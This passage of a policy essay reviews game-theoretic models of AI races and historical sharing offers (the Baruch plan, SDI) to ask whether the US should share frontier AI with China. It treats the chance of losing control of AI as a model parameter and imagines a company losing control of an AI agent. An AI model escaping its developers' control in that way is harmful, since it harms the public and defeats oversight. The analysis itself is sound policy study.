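A race leaves less time for safety research even if nobody cuts corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next replaces it. Most of the models leave this out and represent only how much caution each side gives up to win.

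### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much later work extends. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which falls at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
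- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

*e* stands for enmity, or how bad a team thinks it would be for a rival to win. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at full safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

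If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the gap raises the chance to 75%, and closing it makes disaster certain. This result supports opponents of sharing more strongly than any other in this literature.

But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. Since safety in their formula depends on the ratio of the gap to enmity, a transfer that halves both leaves the risk unchanged. A transfer makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than the gap.

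The table shows how the number of teams, their enmity and their information affect the average chance of disaster. Its values come from the model's formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
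| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. More information about capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take risks.

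### When small leads decide the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. Two states again trade safety for speed, with the same payoffs, but a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 73% chance if *m* is 10.

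Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to help a state win. Decisiveness also determines whether closing the gap helps. Solving their equations for two states that know they are equal gives each a safety level of 2/(*me*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the results are:

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, decisive race (*m* = 10) | Chance of disaster, luck matters more (*m* = 2) |
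|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 8% |
| 1 | 18% | 8% |

In the decisive race, closing the gap is very dangerous. When luck matters more, closing the gap makes the race safer, because equal states gain too little from cutting corners to do it, while a laggard that expects to lose still takes some risk.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that more effort would produce a bomb, and the United States raised spending sharply. An AI race would be decisive if more chips predictably produced better systems, and less so if progress depended on an insight nobody had had yet.

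A leader that shares its best model also reveals how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when such openness shows they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when it shows they are close. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above it.

The paper illustrates both effects with history. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its intercontinental missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that it could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. Proof of how few the Soviets had might have slowed the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the space race by revealing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead.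 The United States revived a delayed project and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the paper offers only one case for each combination of gap and openness, and the Cold War would have given both sides reasons to build anyway.

Sharing can be dangerous in a decisive race because it brings the two states close together in capability and lets both know they are close. It also leaves the loser with a powerful system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both states became less careful, because each gained less from its own caution. In the version where states know neither their own capability nor their rival's, with enmity at 0.9, each state's safety level is 45% lower if both contribute equally to the risk than if only the winner contributes.

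### A laggard that gambles

A state in these models cannot wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, added that choice:

- Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may move up a level after each period.
- In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology at any level up to its own.
- Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is riskier than deploying one level below. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and causes no disasters.
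- An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on.
- The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster.

Suppose a laggard at level 1 faces a leader at level 2, and each attempt by the laggard has a 14% chance of ending the race, including an 11% chance of disaster. If the laggard is sure to lose by waiting, an attempt is worthwhile when 0.14*e* is greater than 0.11, so enmity (*e*) has to be above about 0.79. If the laggard reached level 2, it could deploy equally capable technology with a much smaller risk and would have a fair chance of winning by waiting.

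The table applies the model to those figures. As in one of the paper's examples, the cautious version has a 1% risk of disaster, and each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level.

| Enmity | Chance the race ends in disaster, laggard one level behind | Chance after the laggard catches up to level 2 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | Both wait until they master the technology |
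| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% | Both wait while there is a gap, then deploy cautiously |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | The leader deploys cautiously, and so does the laggard once it catches up |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% | The laggard gambles until it catches up |

Stafford and colleagues proved the general pattern for a range of cases. When the laggard catches up, the shared risk falls if enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology has a decent chance of winning. The risk rises if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, whatever the gap. The pattern also holds with three states, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

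A partial transfer could be worse than no transfer or a full one. A very weak laggard does not gamble because it would probably fail. With somewhat better technology, it might gamble because it would have a chance of succeeding but would still expect to lose if it waited. Proposals to give a rival models a few generations behind the best could create this risk. Sharing the best model may create it too, if Parrack is right that most of the American lead lies in computing power. China would then become more capable but remain well behind.

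### Why safer technology can invite riskier use

Sharing only safety methods avoids most of these problems, but when a dangerous technology becomes somewhat safer, states may start using it where they would previously have held back. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel out or even reverse the benefit of the safety improvement.

In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3, and a state can choose between its most powerful version of a technology and a weaker one with a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it at level 2, even when they are tied. If safety research reduces that risk to 16%, both states use the powerful version at every stage. The technology has become safer, but the risk of each attempt at level 2 has risen from at most 5% to 16%.

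Improvements after that point do reduce the danger, because the states are already using the powerful version and cannot become bolder. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals will use their most powerful systems anyway. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back from using partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest gain in reliability might persuade them to deploy these weapons too soon.

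A leader could reduce this problem by waiting to share a method until it removes most of the danger. It could also work on making a less powerful system safer, which would give the rival a reason to choose that system over a more powerful one. But waiting increases the risk if the rival is already deploying its riskiest systems, and the leader may not know whether it is.

### Whether the two states would rather pause

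Rivals can also slow down or stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), studies two equal countries developing AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

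Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c* by accelerating. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If *c* is larger, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

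Sharing could change the kind of game by making second place less bad. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 1.5. Accelerating alone gains a country 2, which is more than *c*, so both accelerate. If each could count on the winner to share enough to raise *B* to 6, the gain would fall to 1, which is less than *c*, and it would be stable for both to keep the normal pace. But each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to do so, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. They also found that restraint is easier to sustain when the breakthrough is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

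Fear of disaster can make restraint possible without any transfer. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, considers two sides that can each choose whether to build superintelligence. If one side holds back, building is worthwhile for the other only if the chance of losing control is low enough. The limit is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The harm from losing the race does not affect this limit, because a side cannot lose if its rival has held back. It does affect how much a side suffers if it holds back, trusting its rival to do the same, and the rival builds anyway.

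These two models have no leader or laggard, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a gap between the rivals. Each state races or pauses, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest in which capability largely determines the winner. It expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win.

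| Cost of losing control | Wide gap (leader has a 95% chance if both race) | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader pauses, laggard races (3% risk) | Both race (15% risk) |
| 3 | Leader pauses, laggard races (3% risk) | Both pause if they trust each other (no risk), otherwise both race (15%) |
| 5 | Both pause (no risk) | Both pause if they trust each other (no risk), otherwise both race (15%) |

When the states fear losing control only a little, closing the gap makes the leader join the race. When they fear it more, closing the gap can persuade the laggard to stop, but only if each side trusts the other. When they fear it a lot, a wide gap is safest, because the leader pauses in any case and the laggard then prefers to pause too. A transfer that closed the gap without building trust would raise the risk in all three cases.

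In the newest of these models, a leader may deliberately let its rival catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then advance no faster than safety allows. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

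The firms always race if the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, both unconditional racing and restraint can be equilibria, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one such case, a leader facing a rival that never slows down expects a payoff of 0.345 from racing and 0.340 from slowing, so it races. If the danger is high enough, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint can be. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before the other responds.

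Sharing would bring the two firms level sooner, but it would not prevent any disasters while the follower catches up, because only the more capable firm creates risk in this model. This reasoning would not apply to a follower that is careless with weaker systems.

### What follows for sharing

Sharing affects both the gap and enmity. A narrower gap can raise or lower the risk, while lower enmity either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged.

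| Case | Effect of a narrower gap | Effect of lower enmity | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leads decide the race, and each side knows the other's level | More risk | Less risk | Harmful unless enmity falls by enough to make up for the smaller gap |
| Luck matters, enmity is high, and the laggard could win by gambling | Less risk | Less risk | Helpful |
| Enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to gamble | More risk, though sometimes only slightly | Less risk or no change | Depends on which effect is larger |
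| Enmity is so low that both sides wait for safe technology | No change | No change | Little to gain |

The United States and China are bitter rivals, and the best Chinese models are some months behind, so one of the first two rows probably fits them best. Which one depends on whether a few months' lead would decide the outcome, and experts disagree about that. People who think it would decide the outcome have the most reason to fear a close race, but also the most reason to expect a desperate laggard.

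Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity in these models can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Sharing may do little about an old rivalry. It could do more about the fear of losing, since a state that expects to receive the winner's technology has less to lose from coming second, but only while it expects the sharing to continue. Sharing could also raise the leader's own enmity, because a better-armed rival would be more dangerous if it won.

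A leader can try to lower enmity without narrowing the gap, for example through a bargain like the one Stafford and Trager studied, which holds the gap steady. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the size of the gap as the main thing to adjust, and suggest that trust-building institutions may work better.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the decision to share. Each takes the gap and the level of enmity as given, so it can show the effects of changing them but not how much a transfer would change them. Most also assume that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would race in cases where the models predict a pause. The models also leave out preventive attacks, although advocates of sharing expect a lower risk of such attacks to be one of its main benefits.

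The most important omission is third parties. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state wins, although they accept that the loser might still build its own system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two states and likewise leaves out private companies and smaller states. Stafford and colleagues count terrorists obtaining a weapon as a disaster, but in their model the probability of this depends on how cautiously a state deploys the technology, not on how many places it could be stolen from.

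The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues come closest to covering the risk of a leak, because they allow for more competitors. With enmity at 0.5, μ at 2 and everyone's capabilities known, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 32%. If a shared model leaked and helped another state join the race, the added danger could outweigh a good deal of reassurance. These figures leave out the danger from a criminal group with a stolen copy, because it would not be competing in the race.

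## Would a rival believe the offer and change its behaviour?

An offer to share can reduce the risk of war only if that risk is real and the rival believes the offer. The race models do not show whether either condition holds. Studies of preventive attack give some idea of the risk. The closest precedents for whether a rival would believe the offer are American offers to the Soviet Union over the atomic bomb in 1945–46 and over missile defence in 1985–86.

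### How likely is a preventive attack?

Patell and Guest note that writers differ dramatically on how likely war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at RAND at the low one. Burdette's team listed the conditions that push states towards preventive action and applied them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, their paper, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

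There are several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and leaders who dismiss it would not start a war over it. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean striking a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither has an obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

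Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A government might do so again if it expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* finds preventive war particularly plausible if the state about to gain that advantage cannot or will not commit in advance to not dominating others.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the risk could be low now and, as Rendall and colleagues warn, rise quickly once one side's AI is visibly improving itself. Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which gave Chinese officials a reason to wonder how close that point was. A low estimate made in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

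Burdette's team also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes the leader the more likely attacker, striking because the laggard is about to catch up, whereas advocates of sharing mostly worry about an attack by a frightened laggard. Sharing would still have some value, since it would reassure a laggard that expects to be bombed as it closes the gap. But the leader could provide much of that reassurance by making clear that it would not attack.

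Sabotage is cheaper than war and easier to deny, so a laggard may well try it first. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the threat of sabotage can slow AI development only while security at the main projects is within a narrow range, good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. Security may be in that range today, when training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If training needed fewer chips, or the leader improved its security, the laggard would no longer be able to see or stop the leader's work, so reassurance would be worth more than it is now.

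Sharing would do little to resolve the dispute over Taiwan, one of the more likely causes of a war between the United States and China. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could help turn a crisis there into war. A copy of an American model would not settle Taiwan's status, and it could make the island's chips more valuable to China, which would need them to run the model.

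An offer could increase the fear it is meant to calm. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the RAND paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He described a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since explaining how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason to attack. A leader that offered its best model to prevent a war would be telling its rival that the model was worth fighting over. The offer is most useful when the rival is already afraid, and could do harm when it is not.

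### The atomic bomb, 1945–46

In September 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, wanted to approach the Soviet Union about them. He had earlier asked whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state before that state granted its citizens personal liberty. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he concluded that Soviet leaders would resent any such condition. He also warned that if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," their distrust would grow and they would race to build their own bomb.

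Stimson proposed a direct offer to the Soviet Union, with British backing. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use a bomb without the others' consent. The three countries might also share civil uses of atomic energy. According to a note in the State Department files, Stimson did not recommend revealing how to make the bomb.

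Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that sharing might help the Soviet Union get the bomb a little sooner. He thought that whether it took four years or twenty mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union was a willing partner by then. He believed that, in general, "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him."

The Soviet Union never received this offer. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes how Stimson presented it to the Cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. His main point was that the United States should approach the Soviet Union directly, but the discussion turned to sharing information about the bomb. Navy Secretary James Forrestal called the bomb the property of the American people. That month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of congressmen polled opposed sharing atomic secrets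 with other countries. President Truman told Stimson that he agreed, but in October he named only Britain and Canada as partners for the first talks.

Secretary of State James Byrnes had meanwhile tried the opposite approach. He went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping the American monopoly would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and conceded little. Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. He later adopted a plan by Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, for cooperation in stages through the United Nations, the kind of forum Stimson had warned against.

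A committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, then asked a group of experts led by David Lilienthal to work out the details. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium and run every dangerous activity, while states kept civil research and power plants. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the report dealt with the fear of betrayal. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be left far behind if the scheme collapsed. The United States would keep making bombs until the authority existed. Acheson's committee wrote in a covering letter, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that the plan required the United States to disclose information but that it could do so in stages.

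Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it harsher. Acheson's group had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources as the first step. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal to ban the bomb first and discuss enforcement afterwards.

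| Proposal | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would have to do | Who takes the first big risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Further bomb production, and free use of existing bombs | Stop its own bomb work and accept a shared veto on use | Both at once |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Its bombs, materials and plants, in stages | Hand its uranium and dangerous plants to the authority | Unclear, since the report left the stages open |
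| Baruch, June 1946 | Its bombs, once the authority could stop anyone else from building one | Reveal its resources and give up its veto on atomic matters | The Soviet Union |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect | Promise not to make any | The United States |

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to go first. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States did not know about its atomic research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto," because the Americans could have left after the early stages having given up very little. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland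 abstained. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about how sincere either side was. The Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have been a sincere proposal, and Baruch may have toughened it to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. But at least one historian has called his version an obvious propaganda ploy. Newly published cables show Molotov persuading Stalin to accept international inspection in principle. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway warns that this does not mean either man wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that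 Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined," meaning any one of several causes would have been enough. The United States relied on the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. The two countries were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe think a better-designed offer would probably have failed too, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces.

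The timing may have mattered as much as the terms. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished. By the time Stimson wrote his memorandum, the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and Stalin had decided to catch up. A rival that has already made that commitment has less reason to stop in exchange for a promise. If the same is true of AI, the leader would have to make its offer before it shows what its most powerful system can do.

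Withholding the bomb did not gain the United States much time either. Many American officials expected the monopoly to last many years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Stimson's memorandum, which was the shortest time he had estimated. But Stalin probably would have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered, so sharing might only have given it to him sooner.

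An agreement on AI would be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons in one respect. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons add little security once a state can be sure of striking back, whereas no such plateau is visible for AI. A state that has received one good model would therefore still have to worry about its rival's next one. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe consider relations between today's great powers less zero-sum than those of 1946, and today's governments know far more about each other.

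### Missile defence, 1985–86

President Ronald Reagan came closer to offering a rival an actual strategic capability. In 1983 he began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a shield could attack without worrying about retaliation. Reagan replied that the United States would share it. At the Geneva summit in November 1985 he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, and suggested that each country open its missile-defence laboratories to the other's experts.

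Reagan set out terms in a July 1986 letter. For five years, both countries would limit themselves to the research and testing that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed. After that, a country that wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two countries did not agree within two years, either could deploy alone. The United States would therefore have had to negotiate about sharing, but could have deployed defences without an agreement to share their benefits.

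At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share space defences seriously. The United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or dairy machinery, he said, so why would it give away its most advanced defence? He wanted both countries to keep their work on space defences inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal, although the two men had come close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons.

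Most historians accept that Reagan meant what he said, but many of his own officials thought sharing was unworkable or unwise. Gorbachev therefore had good reason to doubt the offer even if he believed Reagan, who would leave office long before there was anything to share. Historians disagree more sharply about how SDI affected Soviet policy. Some think it pushed Gorbachev towards concessions, while others stress that Soviet scientists told him it could be countered cheaply and that he had his own reasons to want disarmament. In February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits on SDI as a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The two countries signed that treaty in December, and each let the other's inspectors watch it destroy the missiles.

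An offer to share frontier AI would be easier to believe than Reagan's in one respect, because he was promising a technology that did not exist, while a leader in AI could hand over a working model the same day. But the rival would still have to judge whether that model was the leader's best. Patell and Guest note that the tools for verifying even known AI systems are at an early stage, and that ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. A model that came without such checks might look like a way of keeping the rival content while the leader worked on something better.

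In 1946 and 1986, the Soviet Union wanted the United States to limit an American weapon more than it wanted a share of that weapon. Gromyko asked for the destruction of the American bombs, and Gorbachev asked Reagan to keep SDI in the laboratory. Granting either request would have left the Soviet Union less exposed without making it depend on American generosity. Two cases from one rivalry are weak evidence, but they suggest that a leader should find out what its rival wants before assuming that it wants access.

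### Experiments on assurances

Researchers have also used surveys to study when people believe a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest cite 2021 work by Matthew Cebul and colleagues as finding that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. Takei concluded from a survey experiment published in 2025 that audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public promise, can make assurances credible.

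Both findings suggest that a leader is more credible if it has a good record and makes its promises in public. But survey respondents judge an imaginary dispute that poses no danger to them, and, unlike a rival government, they have no officials whose job is to assume the worst.

Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, and their doubt applies especially to promises to share. In 1945 most Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with anyone. If voters felt the same about AI, a president who broke a promise to send China the next model might become more popular for it. Chinese officials would know this, so a public promise to share would bind a president much less than a public threat would.

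### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Chinese officials could easily repeat Gorbachev's objection today. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep export controls while coordinating with China on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will go on leading China. A sudden offer of a frontier model from the same government would be hard to reconcile with these positions.

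Amodei proposed a slowdown under which China would have stayed behind throughout, and China's commerce ministry saw the plan as a bid for hegemony. That reaction suggests that Chinese officials will suspect containment whenever an American safety proposal comes with measures to hold China back. It does not prove that Beijing would reject a slowdown on equal terms.

Formal contact had nearly lapsed before this year. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the official dialogue on AI last met in May 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. At the Washington summit in September, the two governments set up the regular dialogue and the channel for AI incidents.

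The two sides described the agreement in almost the same words but gave it different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue." Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the difference matters less than it seems. The two leaders do differ on the danger. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

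The governments also agreed to a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The memorandum may do more to prevent an accidental war than the AI channel, since a false alarm caused by a military AI system would probably reach commanders first. The Chinese statement contained few details, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, but some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

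None of these agreements gives China any American capability, and they require little trust from either side. A government can give private assurances without giving anything up, but Patell and Guest see several uses for regular talks. Officials who meet often can form a view of each other's aims and notice when those aims change. They can also negotiate stronger commitments. The leader can find out whether the rival believes its assurances and whether the rival is considering an attack, which the leader might otherwise learn only when the attack came.

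Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, set out her view of the dialogue shortly before the Washington summit. A Chinese summary of her article, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), lists three aims: managing shared risks, building technical confidence, and keeping competition over AI from leading to a crisis. She accepts that talks cannot end the strategic competition. Xiao is a scholar and does not speak for the government. None of her aims requires the United States to hand over a model, and technical confidence sounds closer to what verification would provide.

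A channel for reporting AI incidents between Washington and Beijing could serve as a small first test. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent and Washington told Beijing within hours, before the press found out. Because the admission would be embarrassing and might expose a weakness, Beijing would learn something from it that it could not learn from a speech. China could respond in kind after its own next accident. A few such exchanges would give each government a record by which to judge a larger offer, though they would not show how either would behave with a decisive advantage.

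## How much danger does one more holder add?

Sharing adds danger only during the time the rival would have needed to catch up on its own. How much it adds depends on how long that time is and, even more, on who gets to use the model during it.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one capability index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and gets similar results. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

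In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated networks to break into. One network has about twenty machines, and attacking it involves 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute then checked the age of the closed models that did equally well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made the same kind of comparison for Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, released in August 2026.

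| Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (UK AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
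| GLM-5.3 (Barry) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so open models have been catching up. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation, gives a range of 3 to 12 months for Chinese AI in general.

Other reports make the gap sound much smaller because they compare test scores, and a small difference in score can amount to a generation of models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford University finding that the two countries' best models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the difference at about 3% in October. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only 8 points since January 2026. That is about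 the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and open models took four months on average to close it.

Even a gap in months depends on how one measures it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals of weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. The measured gap therefore depends on whether one compares it with the next stronger or next weaker American model. Fitting a smooth curve to each country's progress avoids this choice, but each curve is based on a handful of releases.

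Seven months is a reasonable central estimate for a model that has already been released. It is too short for a model that the leader's companies have finished but not released, since nearly all these comparisons use released models. If the US government wanted to reassure China by sharing the best system in the country, that system would probably be an unreleased one.

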